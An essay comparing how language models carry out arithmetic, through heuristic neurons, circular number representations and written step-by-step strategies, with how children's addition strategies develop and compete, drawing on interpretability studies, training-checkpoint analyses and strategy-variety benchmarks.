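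If the heuristics are pieces of a digit-by-digit calculation, researchers would have mistaken one method for many by examining neurons separately. Siegler found the opposite mistake in research on children, where averaging solution times made several strategies look like one.

If the heuristics are independent, the model has a mixture, but only of partial rules. An ensemble of methods, which Kantamneni and Tegmark raise only as a possibility, would be closer to what children do if each method could produce an answer alone. None of these studies identifies two complete methods that one model uses for the same sum.

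The evidence suggests that Llama-3.1-8B's arithmetic is something between a bag of heuristics and a single algorithm. Its neurons are too well organised to be called a bag, but researchers still can't explain how it combines two numbers, and the circles don't account for all of its behaviour. Calling its method a single algorithm would remove the mixture of strategies from the comparison with children, but it wouldn't make the model more like a child, because no strategy researchers have described in children adds the same two numbers on several circles at once.

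## How heuristics form in training, beside how children's strategies change

Researchers can use checkpoints to trace how a model's arithmetic developed during training, much as they can film the same children year after year. Nikankin and colleagues did this for one of their four models and found that its heuristics mostly accumulated. In children, by contrast, an early strategy such as counting-all becomes more common, then less common, and remains available for years. Counting also seems to teach children to recall answers, but there is no good evidence that a model's own calculations do the same for it.

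### Heuristics across Pythia's checkpoints

Nikankin and colleagues studied Pythia-6.9B, whose checkpoints are public. They examined the final model, at step 143,000, and earlier checkpoints at intervals of 10,000 steps, going back to step 23,000. This was the earliest checkpoint they considered good at arithmetic, although even the final model got only 30% of additions right.

Of the neurons that matched a heuristic in the final model, the share that already matched the same heuristic at earlier checkpoints grew gradually over training.

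This is weaker evidence of accumulation than it may seem, because the comparison counts only the heuristic neurons that are in the final model. If Pythia always had 1,000 heuristic neurons and training replaced a random 10% of them every 10,000 steps, about 28% of the final neurons would be in place at step 23,000 and 53% at step 83,000. The share would rise even though the total never changed.

A better measure is how much the lasting neurons contributed. At each checkpoint, the researchers tested the circuit with all the neurons that matched a heuristic at that time, and then with only those that also matched it in the final model. Pythia lost some heuristics during training, but the lasting neurons achieved, on average, 79% of what all the heuristic neurons did.

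The 79% is an average over checkpoints, so the figure for the earliest ones may be lower. It also depends on how neurons are labeled. A neuron whose overlap with a heuristic fell from 61% to 59% would lose its label even though its behavior had barely changed. If a heuristic moved from one neuron to another, the researchers would count one loss and one gain.

They also tested whether Pythia had relied on some other mechanism earlier in training. At each checkpoint, they took 50 correctly answered problems per operation and switched off 5, 10 or 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics fit the problem. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons. With 25 neurons off in each layer, accuracy fell almost to zero at every checkpoint.

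This is good evidence that Pythia needed its heuristics to answer correctly from step 23,000 onwards. But Pythia had completed 16% of its training by then, and the researchers analysed no earlier checkpoints, so a different method could have dominated at step 5,000 and disappeared before step 23,000.

They could also have missed a method that mostly gave wrong answers, because they tested only problems that Pythia solved. This matters for the comparison with children, whose early methods are often inaccurate. Many of the answers the Swiss four-year-olds gave without using their fingers were probably guesses, and a study of only their correct answers would have made guessing look much rarer than it was.

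### Small models learn addition in parts

Researchers can follow a small model from its first training step. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer model to add two five-digit numbers, with a separate token for each digit. They divided column addition into parts, including these:

| Part | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic addition | Add the two digits in a column and ignore carries | 7 + 5 gives 2 |
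| Using a carry | Add 1 if the column to the right produced a carry | In 27 + 35, the tens column becomes 2 + 3 + 1 |
| Passing a carry on | Notice that a column adding up to 9 will itself carry if it receives a carry | In 45 + 55, the tens column becomes 4 + 5 + 1 |

They then tracked the model's loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the right digit. Each digit of the answer had its own learning curve. The units digit, which never receives a carry, quickly reached the lowest loss. In the middle columns, the loss fell sooner on sums that needed only basic addition than on those that also needed a carry. The model never became reliable on sums such as 445 + 555, where a carry must pass through several columns.

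Quirke and Barez could explain this order from the task itself. Learning a common case reduces a model's loss more than learning a rare one, and the model can't use a carry correctly before it can add the digits in a column. Two random digits add up to 10 or more in 45% of cases and to exactly 9 in 10%. A column that adds up to 9 next to one that produces a carry therefore occurs in only about 4.5% of cases, so learning to handle it reduces the loss only a little.

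Qiu and colleagues repeated much of this analysis with a similar one-layer model and extended it to multiplication and division. Their model also learned the units digit fastest. In learning to multiply a long number by a single digit, it learned the basic products before it learned to use carries.

They also found that the model's attention heads were somewhat specialised. In multiplication, switching off one head raised the loss on basic products from almost 0 to 5.6, while switching off either of the other two raised it to only 0.3 or 0.6. A second head mattered most for carries, and the third mattered most for carries that pass through several columns. The heads handle different parts of one calculation, so none is a strategy that could replace another, as retrieval can replace counting.

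### Learning easier parts first is not specifically human

Qiu and colleagues suggest that such models may share cognitive processes with human learners. They argue that models, like people, learn simpler subtasks sooner, and that methods which help people also help models.

The order of learning is weak evidence that children and models share learning processes, because almost any learner that improves by reducing its errors will master the common, simple parts of a task before rare parts that depend on them. Quirke and Barez predicted the same order without assuming anything about people. To support the claim, researchers would need a similarity they wouldn't expect from learners in general, such as a model making children's characteristic mistakes.

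Working from the units digit, writing out intermediate steps, and adding layers to the model all helped. Qiu and colleagues compare the added layers to greater cognitive capacity in people. On multiplications of two five-digit numbers, the basic model got 0% right, compared with 80.2% when it wrote out its steps and 99.6% when it also produced the digits in reverse order.

But a simpler explanation for these gains is that the best order follows from the arithmetic, so people and models can both benefit from it without having similar processes. In multiplication, each digit of the answer depends on carries from its right, so starting on the right leaves less to work out at each step. Long division runs from left to right, and the reverse order lowered a deeper model's accuracy on it from 65.1% to 30.1%.

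One of their results suggests that the model was not dividing as people do. In long division, the units digit comes last and depends on the remainder from the earlier steps, so a child who got the tens digit wrong would usually get the units digit wrong too. When the basic model divided eight-digit numbers, it got the tens digit of the answer right 10.5% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, but the units digit right 90.5% of the time.

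Qiu and colleagues explain that the model can narrow down the answer's units digit from the last digits of the two numbers. For example, if a number ending in 4 divides exactly by a number ending in 6, the answer must end in 4 or 9. This is a partial rule, like the heuristics in larger models, and it bypasses the procedure children learn.

Some models learn the units digit last. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer models to add four numbers between 0 and 999. The models learned the thousands digit of the total first and the units digit last. The order was the same even when the researchers had the models write the answer backwards, starting with the units.

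Zhao and colleagues think that a model first learns the strongest correlations in its training data. If one of the numbers being added is large, the total is likely to be large, so a single hundreds digit helps predict the thousands digit of the answer. A single units digit doesn't help predict the last digit, because if one number ends in 7 and the others are random, the total is equally likely to end in any of the ten digits.

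It isn't clear why the two studies found opposite orders, since their models differed in several ways. One possible reason is that two numbers have only 100 combinations of units digits, while four numbers have 10,000. The order seems to depend on the model and its training data, so a match with the order in which schools teach column addition could be a coincidence.

### Circles that compete to join one calculation

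Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) also observed competition inside networks as they learn. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, they trained small networks on modular addition, in which totals start again from zero at a fixed number, like the hours on a clock. These networks represent numbers as points on circles, as Llama-3.1-8B seems to do.

Each possible circle arranges the numbers in a different order. With 59 numbers, there are 29 possible circles, and a new network contains a weak, random version of each. After training, only three to five circles remained strong, and the others had shrunk almost to nothing. Circles that were stronger at the start tended to survive more often, with a correlation of 0.85. Circles that held up best in the first few training steps also had an advantage. Networks that used more numbers to represent each input kept more circles.

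This resembles Siegler's simulations, in which strategies also gain and lose strength, but each of Siegler's strategies can produce an answer alone, and a single circle could not. When Ding and colleagues kept only one circle, the network failed. With two, its loss was still high, and with three, it was close to zero. The circles competed during training, but the network had to combine the surviving ones to solve each problem.

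The losing circles also disappeared much more completely than children's old strategies do. This may be partly because training included a strong penalty on large weights, which constantly shrinks any part of the network that contributes too little to its performance. Weak circles might last longer under a milder penalty.

### Following a procedure before knowing the number facts

The closest parallel to counting that leads to retrieval comes from a model trained on worked examples. Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, used GASING, an Indonesian method of teaching arithmetic that works from left to right and corrects earlier digits when a carry appears. For 347 + 285, the steps are:

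- 3 + 2 = 5, so write 5.
- 4 + 8 = 12, so raise the 5 to 6 and write 2, giving 62.
- 7 + 5 = 12, so raise the 2 to 3 and write 2, giving 632.

They turned this method into a program, wrote out its steps in Indonesian, and trained a small model with 86 million parameters on 90,000 worked problems. The problems covered all four operations with numbers of up to three digits. By the end of training, the model got more than 80% of new problems right.

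The model learned to follow the procedure before it could do the arithmetic involved. The researchers blocked a later step from using the earlier step it should depend on. This disrupted the model's predictions more than blocking an irrelevant step did, even when few of its final answers were right. Many of its mistakes at that stage were in small sums and products, and these errors carried through to the final answer.

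Accuracy then rose from below 10% to about 60%, while errors in the individual steps became less common. Between training steps 3,000 and 12,500, the correct digit became easier to detect in the model's last layers just before the model wrote it. Lumbantobing and Situngkir compare this to *mencongak*, the Indonesian term for mental arithmetic, in which people produce the answer to a simple sum without working through steps.

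The model may well have learned to retrieve these small sums, but it didn't learn them by working them out. In GASING, 7 + 5 is a single step, with no counting beneath it. A child who doesn't remember the sum can count to 12 and may later remember the answer. The model had no slower method to fall back on, so it wrote a wrong number until it knew the answer. It learned the number facts used in the procedure from the training text.

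In Siegler's simulation, miscounting reinforces wrong answers, but training did not reinforce the language model's own mistakes in this way. If the model gave a high probability to 13 for 7 + 5, training would lower that probability, because the answer in the training text is 12.

Reinforcement learning could provide a closer parallel, because the model generates its own answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Lumbantobing and Situngkir didn't use it. To test the parallel, researchers could take a model that can count to a total in writing but can't yet answer directly, and reward it only for correct written counts. They would then check whether its direct answers improved more on the sums it had practised than on similar sums it hadn't. They would need this comparison to rule out a general improvement.

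There is better evidence that one part of a model can help another part develop. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit in their training sums with a random one, the model failed to learn the lower digits. The same happened when they left the sums correct but excluded the thousands digit from the loss, so that the model was not trained to predict it.

They think that learning the higher digits gives a model information about carries, which it needs to learn the lower ones. A sum of two numbers shows how this could work. If a column contains a 9 and produces no carry, the other digit must be 0 and the answer digit must be 9. So knowing about the carry creates a connection between one input digit and the answer digit that wasn't there before.

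Counting gives a child a complete answer that she can later recall without counting, whereas the thousands digit and the units digit are only parts of the same answer. None of these studies has found a model learning a faster mechanism from the answers a slower one produced.

### Fading strategies and lasting heuristics

Counting-all rose and then faded among the Swiss children, but the fall didn't mean that they had lost the ability to count.

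Pythia's heuristics show no comparable rise and fall. Most of the heuristics that were important at each checkpoint were still there at the end of training, alongside new ones. About one-fifth of the contribution came from other neurons. These may have shared a method that rose and fell, or they may have held scattered rules that training weakened, but Nikankin and colleagues didn't report which.

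Children's old strategies and Pythia's early heuristics also persist in different ways. A child who still knows how to count from one can leave that strategy unused when she recalls an answer, but an early heuristic that remains in Pythia still affects the answer whenever the numbers fit its pattern.

A new rule can interfere with an older one. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to determine which of two four-digit numbers was larger, or whether they were equal. After about 200 steps, it became worse at comparing pairs that differed only in the thousands digit, such as 5,293 and 4,293. It had begun to treat matching digits as a sign of equality, and three of the four digits in these pairs match. Its performance on these pairs later recovered.

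The model's accuracy on these pairs rose, fell and rose again. The dip came from two rules affecting the same answer, so this pattern isn't an overlapping wave in Siegler's sense. Children can also do worse for a while when they try something new, but kindergartners in the studies were usually right the first time they used a new addition strategy.

### How to look for waves in a model

A method for measuring waves already exists for a different task. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model could pick the country that appears more often in its training text (France), the one that comes first or last in the question, or the one with the larger area (Brazil).

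At each checkpoint, the researchers tried to predict the model's choices from these three factors, then removed one factor at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. If removing the countries' frequency made them much worse, the model's choices at that checkpoint depended heavily on frequency.

They first trained small models on ordinary text with a few artificial comparisons mixed in. When these made up 0.1% of the training data, reliance on frequency peaked at about step 200 and had mostly faded by step 1,000. Reliance on position came next, and the true areas began to influence the models' answers at around step 2,500. Even late in training, though, the models were more accurate when the correct country was also the more common one. The researchers saw the same phases in the same order in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, although some phases were missing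 for some tasks and model sizes.

These curves look more like overlapping waves than anything found in Pythia. Each rule can also answer the question alone, which is easy when there are only two options. But the analysis combines many questions at each checkpoint, so it can't distinguish a model that follows frequency on some questions and area on others from one that weighs both on every question. Siegler found the same problem with children's average solution times.

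To find waves in a model's arithmetic, researchers would first need to identify two mechanisms that can each produce correct sums while the other is switched off. They would then have to work out which mechanism produced each answer at closely spaced checkpoints from the start of training. They should include wrong answers, which may be the clearest sign of an early method. For example, one mechanism might tend to miss by 1 and another by 10.

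Researchers should also trace early mechanisms forward, not only trace the final model's mechanisms back to their origins. For Pythia, they could take the heuristic neurons at step 23,000 and measure their contribution at every later checkpoint. If heuristics only accumulate, most of these neurons should keep contributing. If heuristics come in waves, an early group should contribute less and less as another takes over.

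The older mechanism would have to remain usable after its contribution fell. The fall alone wouldn't be enough, because the circles in Ding and colleagues' networks also faded and never came back. Researchers could switch off the newer mechanism late in training and see whether the older one still produced correct answers. They would also need to find problems on which the intact model still used the older one, as a child may still count from one on 5 + 5 after learning to count on for 9 + 1.

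## Choosing one strategy or adding many partial answers

A child usually gets each answer from one strategy, whereas many of Llama3-8B's heuristics contribute to the same answer. A system that picks one method per problem can do no better on that problem than its best method, but adding the scores from many heuristics can produce an exact answer that none of them could find alone. The contrast has exceptions, since children sometimes seem to have two strategies active at once, and models carry out whole strategies when they write out their working.

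### An average or a product

Suppose a child uses strategy $s$ on a problem with probability $w_s$, and the strategy then gives the answer $a$ with probability $P_s(a)$. Over many attempts, the chance that she answers $a$ is a weighted average, called a mixture:

$$P_{\text{mixture}}(a) = \sum_s w_s P_s(a)$$

A language model adds logits instead. If part $i$ adds $z_i(a)$ to the logit of $a$, then

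$$P_{\text{sum}}(a) \propto e^{z_1(a) + z_2(a) + \dots} = e^{z_1(a)} \times e^{z_2(a)} \times \dots \propto P_1(a) \times P_2(a) \times \dots$$

where $P_i(a)$ is the probability the model would give $a$ if only part $i$ contributed. Adding logits therefore multiplies probabilities, after which the model rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Machine-learning researchers call this a product of experts.

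An idealised version of 36 + 59 shows how much choosing one strategy differs from adding partial answers. One rule gives equal probability to each number from 88 to 97. Another gives equal probability to each of the ten numbers below 100 that end in 5.

| Answer | Rough-size rule | Last-digit rule | Equal mixture | Product, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Each other number from 88 to 97 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
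| Each other number ending in 5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |

Someone who picked one of these rules at random and guessed among the numbers it allows would be wrong 90% of the time. Multiplying leaves only 95, the one number that both rules allow. Counting-on is slow, since it means counting up 36 from 59, but it leads to 95 without any other strategy.

Real heuristics favour some answers without ruling out the rest. Suppose each rule assigned 90% of its probability to the ten numbers it favours and spread the remaining 10% over the other 90 numbers below 100. The product would give 95 a probability of 81%, and the mixture would give it 9%. A model could raise the 81% by adding more rules to the product.

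A system could also average the two rules internally and always give the most probable answer. It would answer 95 too, because 0.1 is more than 0.05, but with little confidence. A child who uses one method on a problem has no such average. If Llama3-8B chose a single method for each sum, that method would have to rank the right answer first on its own for nearly all of the 97% of additions the model gets right. Most of the heuristics researchers have found couldn't do this.

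Multiplying would also help with whole strategies. Suppose counting and memory are each right 80% of the time on some problem, and otherwise both lead to the same wrong answer. Choosing between them gives 80%, while multiplying gives 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. If children combined strategies this way, they would do better on a given problem than they would with their best single strategy. Adults in Siegler and Lemaire's experiments did better when they could choose their strategy, but this doesn't show that they combined strategies, because picking the better one for each problem also raises overall accuracy. Researchers would have to compare accuracy with the best single strategy on each problem separately.

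### When one part is missing

If a child loses strategy $k$ and shares its use among the others in proportion, the mixture becomes

$$P(a) = \frac{\sum_{s \neq k} w_s P_s(a)}{1 - w_k}$$

Nothing changes on the attempts where she would have used another strategy anyway. On the other attempts, she gets a complete answer from a different strategy, which may be slower or less reliable.

Removing a rule from the product affects every problem it contributed to, and the model's answers spread over whatever the remaining rules allow. The idealised model can't distinguish 95 from the other numbers between 88 and 97 without the last-digit rule, or from other numbers ending in 5, such as 5 and 45, without the rough-size rule.

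Models do make errors like these. When researchers removed the long waves from GPT-2 XL, it gave answers that had the right last digit but were the wrong size. Removing the short waves instead led to near misses. Claude 3.5 Haiku likewise got only the last digit wrong when researchers suppressed its features for "ends in 6".

The accurate min-counters in Melbourne still got 58% of the answers right when they had too little time to count, so their remaining strategies could give complete answers.

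The size of the drop in accuracy is weaker evidence about whether the model chooses one strategy or adds many partial answers. Switching off one kind of heuristic in Llama3-8B lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points. A system that chose one method per problem would lose about as much if it relied on the missing method for 30% of problems and had no substitute.

Removing several parts is more informative than removing one, because if the model adds their contributions, the damage should grow with each removal. Suppose the right answer's logit is 6 higher than its only serious rival's, and three heuristics each contribute 2 of that lead. Removing one leaves a lead of 4, removing two leaves 2, and removing all three leaves none.

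| Heuristics switched off | Remaining lead | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 99.8% |
| One | 4 | 98.2% |
| Two | 2 | 88.1% |
| Three | 0 | 50% |

This agrees with Nikankin and colleagues' finding that switching off several heuristics that fitted a problem reduced the model's accuracy far more than switching off one kind. But backup strategies could produce the same pattern. A child who can't count may use decomposition instead, and fail only when she can do neither.

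A better test is to keep one method and remove the rest. A child left with only the min strategy can still solve 3 + 5. Nobody seems to have tested single heuristics in language models this way, so the kinds of errors that models make are the best evidence that their heuristics depend on one another.

### Children who say one thing and gesture another

A child's gestures can reveal a strategy that she doesn't mention. *Transitions in Concept Acquisition* (Goldin-Meadow, Alibali and Church, 1993) reviews studies of nine- and ten-year-olds who solved problems such as 5 + 3 + 4 = _ + 4. The right answer is 8, but many children add up everything before the equals sign and get 12, or add all four numbers and get 16. One child said he had added 5, 3 and 4, but as he spoke he pointed to all four numbers and then to the blank, which matches the procedure of adding all four.

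Such a mismatch might arise only when a child explains her answer. To test this, Goldin-Meadow's team had children solve the problems while remembering a list of words. Children who often produced mismatches got almost every problem wrong, as did children who rarely produced them, but the first group remembered fewer words. The researchers concluded that these children had two procedures active while solving the problem, which left less attention for the words.

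The result fits this explanation, but the researchers compared existing groups of children, who may have differed in other ways. A child who tried one procedure after the other, or hesitated between them, would also have had less attention to spare.

Gestures also suggest that studies based on spoken reports can miss strategies. Among 58 fourth graders, the 35 whose gestures often didn't match their speech used an average of 3.4 procedures over six problems, compared with 2.1 for the other 23. Most of the difference came from procedures that appeared only in gesture.

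A child can have two procedures active without combining their answers. In *What Makes Children Change Their Minds?* (1998), Alibali, McNeil and Perrott interpret strategies that appear only in gesture as ones the child considers but doesn't use to get an answer. They studied 51 fourth graders who had got every problem wrong. An experimenter told some of the children to notice where the equals sign was. Those children kept making gestures that didn't match their speech, while the others did so less often. The children given the hint also came up with more new strategies that they expressed only in gesture. Almost all the new strategies in both groups were wrong, since nobody had told the children how to solve the problems or whether their answers were right.

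Multiplying the support each procedure gives an answer wouldn't help a child who is torn between 12 and 16, because neither procedure supports 8. A model's heuristics are useful together because each one leaves many answers open, usually including the right one.

A closer parallel comes from a task without arithmetic. Children watched an adult pour water from a tall glass into a short, wide dish and judged whether the amount had changed. One child talked about the heights of the containers while her hands showed their widths. Neither height nor width alone settles the question, and a child who considers both may see that the dish's greater width can make up for its lower height. But this child had apparently not yet combined the two.

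Mismatches also seem to be temporary, whereas a model's heuristics keep acting together after training ends. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues describe children who began with one wrong procedure in both speech and gesture, went through a period of mismatches, and ended with one correct procedure in both. Children with many mismatches learned more from instruction.

### A race between counting and remembering

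Two strategies can also run at the same time with only one supplying the answer. In 1988 the psychologist Gordon Logan proposed that people store a separate memory each time they solve a problem. When they meet the problem again, they start calculating and retrieving all these memories at once, and whichever process finishes first supplies the answer.

An invented example shows what practice would do. Suppose a child takes 3 seconds to count out 3 + 5, and each stored memory takes between 2 and 6 seconds to come to mind, with all times equally likely. One memory beats the count 25% of the time. With $n$ memories, the chance that at least one does so is

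$$1 - 0.75^n$$

Retrieval finishes before counting 58% of the time when a child has three memories of a problem, and 94% of the time when she has ten. Retrieval therefore replaces counting gradually, and soonest on the problems she has practised most, without her ever deciding to stop counting. A race between strategies could produce one of Siegler's overlapping waves without any record of how well each strategy works.

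The answers in a race still form a mixture, because each answer comes from whichever process wins. The weight $w_s$ is the probability that process $s$ wins. If a child has counted only to "seven" when memory supplies "eight", the unfinished count adds nothing to the answer.

Other psychologists, including Timothy Rickard, have argued that people can't complete a calculation and a memory retrieval at the same time, so they must choose one. In Hansen and colleagues' simulation, as in Siegler and Shrager's from 1984, the child first tries to remember the sum and counts only if this fails.

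Solution times could help to distinguish these accounts. Suppose researchers timed a child's counting on trials where she could choose her strategy and on trials where she had to count. If she always tries to remember the answer first, counting should take longer when she can choose, because it follows a failed attempt at retrieval. If memory and counting race, counting should be slightly faster when she can choose, because memory would finish before her slowest counts and those trials wouldn't be recorded as counting. In practice, a child who has to count might still remember the answer partway through, which would make the comparison less clear.

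Counting and memory would combine more closely if, as Hansen and colleagues propose, a child using shortcut-sum stops when she reaches a number that feels right. She would need both, because she can't tell where to stop from reciting alone and can't recognise a number until she reaches it. This is probably the best candidate in children's addition for a counterpart to language models' heuristics, but the evidence doesn't clearly favour it over the usual account, in which the child keeps a second tally.

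### Selection without a selector

A race between strategies can favour the right one without any mechanism that compares them. Similarly, the arithmetic problem itself determines which of a model's heuristics take part. A neuron's activation scales its effect on the logits, so a nearly inactive neuron contributes almost nothing. For example, the Llama3-8B neuron for results between 150 and 180 activates on 226 − 68 but should be nearly inactive on 90 − 20.

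Choosing and adding are therefore two ends of a range. If only one neuron were active on each problem, and it raised the logit of only one answer, adding logits would amount to choosing a strategy. The neuron that activates when both numbers in a subtraction are equal comes close, since it raises the logit of 0, and "any number minus itself is 0" is a complete rule. Researchers could keep only neurons of this type and check whether the model still solves 47 − 47. Most heuristics are far from this end of the range, because each leaves many answers possible and many act at once.

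A child's choices also depend on how well each strategy works for her. Researchers haven't found a part of the model that records how well each of its heuristics works.

Treating the heuristics as a product is exact only for contributions that add directly to the final logits. It is an approximation for indirect heuristics, which act mainly through neurons in later layers.

### Whole strategies in written working

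Language models do carry out whole strategies when they write out their working. To solve 98 × 34, a model might write that 100 × 34 is 3,400 and then subtract 68, or it might multiply digit by digit. Once it has written the first step, the later steps usually follow from it. If $P(s)$ is the chance that it writes out strategy $s$, then

$$P(a) = \sum_s P(s) \, P(a \mid s)$$

where $P(a \mid s)$ is the chance of answer $a$ once the model has written strategy $s$. This is the child's mixture again. The model still produces each token by adding logits, so the same system can add partial answers within a step and follow one strategy across steps.

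The variety comes from sampling, in which each token is picked at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. A different token near the start can lead to a different strategy. If the model always takes the most probable token instead, it should write the same working every time for the same problem.

Some models also go through several strategies in one response. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=? (2024)* examined models that write long working before they answer. One response contained 13 solutions, which the researchers sorted into seven strategies. Two of the solutions checked the result by converting the numbers to other systems, such as binary and Roman numerals. Across many problems, a model's second solution often repeated the first approach as a check, its third tended to try something new, and later solutions were less likely to add a new strategy. A child who had worked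 out 2 + 3 would be unlikely to check the answer by converting the numbers to another system, so this variety has little to do with choosing an efficient method.

### How many strategies models can write out

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how many different solutions GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 could give to 80 problems from American mathematics competitions. For comparison, they collected solutions that people had posted on the website Art of Problem Solving and sorted them into 217 strategies.

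One problem is to count the different towers of eight cubes that can be built from two red, three blue and four green cubes, leaving one cube out. A solver can calculate separately how many towers leave out a red, a blue or a green cube, and add 280, 420 and 560 to get 1,260. Or she can notice that putting the leftover cube on top turns each tower into a unique arrangement of all nine cubes, and count those arrangements in one calculation to get 1,260.

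When the researchers asked for one solution, every model got at least 95% of the problems right. When they asked for several strategies, the models gave fewer than the human collection contained:

| Source | Different valid strategies | Average per problem | Share of the 217 human strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human collection | 217 | 2.7 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 184 | 2.3 | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 152 | 1.9 | 59% |
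| GPT-5.4 | 151 | 1.9 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 110 | 1.4 | 46% |

The models also found 50 valid strategies between them that weren't in the human collection.

Models can find more strategies than they give in response to a single request. When the researchers repeated the request twice on 20 of the problems, the total number of different strategies from the four models rose from 144 to 167, and then to 177. After three attempts, Gemini had found 39 of the 55 human strategies for these problems.

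The comparison with children is difficult mainly because the human strategies came from many people. Siegler claims that one child uses several strategies, but a website's collection can't show how many any one contestant knows. Gemini's average of 2.3 could be more than most individuals would offer. The researchers also asked the models for variety, whereas children vary their strategies unprompted. Some of the solutions were probably in the models' training data too.

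The count also depends on how researchers separate one strategy from another. On the cube problem, GPT-5.4 started with all 6,561 ways to colour eight cubes and subtracted those that used too many of one colour. Yang and colleagues grouped this with adding the three cases, but another researcher might call it a separate strategy. The same difficulty affected the count of French children's strategies for two-digit sums.

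Automatic measures could make the opposite mistake and count new wording as a new strategy. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing? (2026)* includes two prompts that help separate these, one for solving a problem by three different methods and one for presenting the same method in three ways. A good measure of strategic variety should score responses to the first prompt much higher.

### Whether the written strategy fits the problem

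Having several strategies is more useful when the one chosen suits the numbers. *SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with matched versions of multiple-choice problems. One version allowed a shortcut, as in 98 × 34, and the control version was meant not to, as in 47 × 40. The paper tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models, with GPT-4.1-mini judging whether each answer used a shortcut.

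When the researchers asked for ordinary step-by-step reasoning on four-digit problems, the models used shortcuts in only 20–39% of answers where one was available. When the researchers asked them to rely on easy calculations and number sense, the share rose to 68–86%. The models could therefore use many shortcuts that they didn't use unprompted, although the instruction to reason step by step may have discouraged shortcuts.

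Longer numbers had some of the same effect without a special prompt. With 16-digit numbers, the models used shortcuts in 37–59% of answers. This resembles Siegler and Jenkins's results when they gave children problems such as 24 + 3, since in both cases the usual method had become very laborious. But the children kept using the min strategy when they returned to small problems. The models could not show such a carry-over because they produced each answer separately.

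The models were poor at judging when a shortcut would help. When asked whether mental arithmetic or a clever observation would make a problem much quicker to solve, GPT-4o-mini answered yes every time, including on all the controls. Llama-3.1-8B scored highest on the controls, at 21%.

Some of these answers may have been reasonable, though. The researchers treat 47 × 40 as a problem without a shortcut, but you can easily subtract 3 × 40 from 50 × 40 to get 1,880. They accept the same trick for 98 × 34. If many controls were like this one, the test exaggerates how poor the models' judgments were.

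The different prompts work somewhat like the choice/no-choice method, because they show how well a model does when it has to rely on one kind of strategy. GPT-4.1-mini did better when prompted towards shortcuts, by up to 15 percentage points on eight-digit problems that allowed a shortcut, so its usual choice of strategy was not the best available. The same prompt lowered accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, so calculating step by step was a sensible default for that model, much as counting was for the accurate min-counters.

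GPT-4.1-mini's gain may not have come only from choosing better strategies, because the prompt improved its accuracy about as much on the controls as on the problems with shortcuts. Zhuang and colleagues also limited each answer to 512 tokens, so some long calculations may have hit the limit before reaching an answer.

The researchers had each model always pick the most probable next token, so they couldn't measure how its strategy would vary on a single problem. Someone could instead sample 100 answers to 98 × 34 and 100 to 73 × 34 from a current model, sort them by strategy, and then require the model to use each strategy in turn to see how well it works on each problem. If the model chose as children do, it would use several strategies on both problems, and use each one more often on the problem where it worked better.
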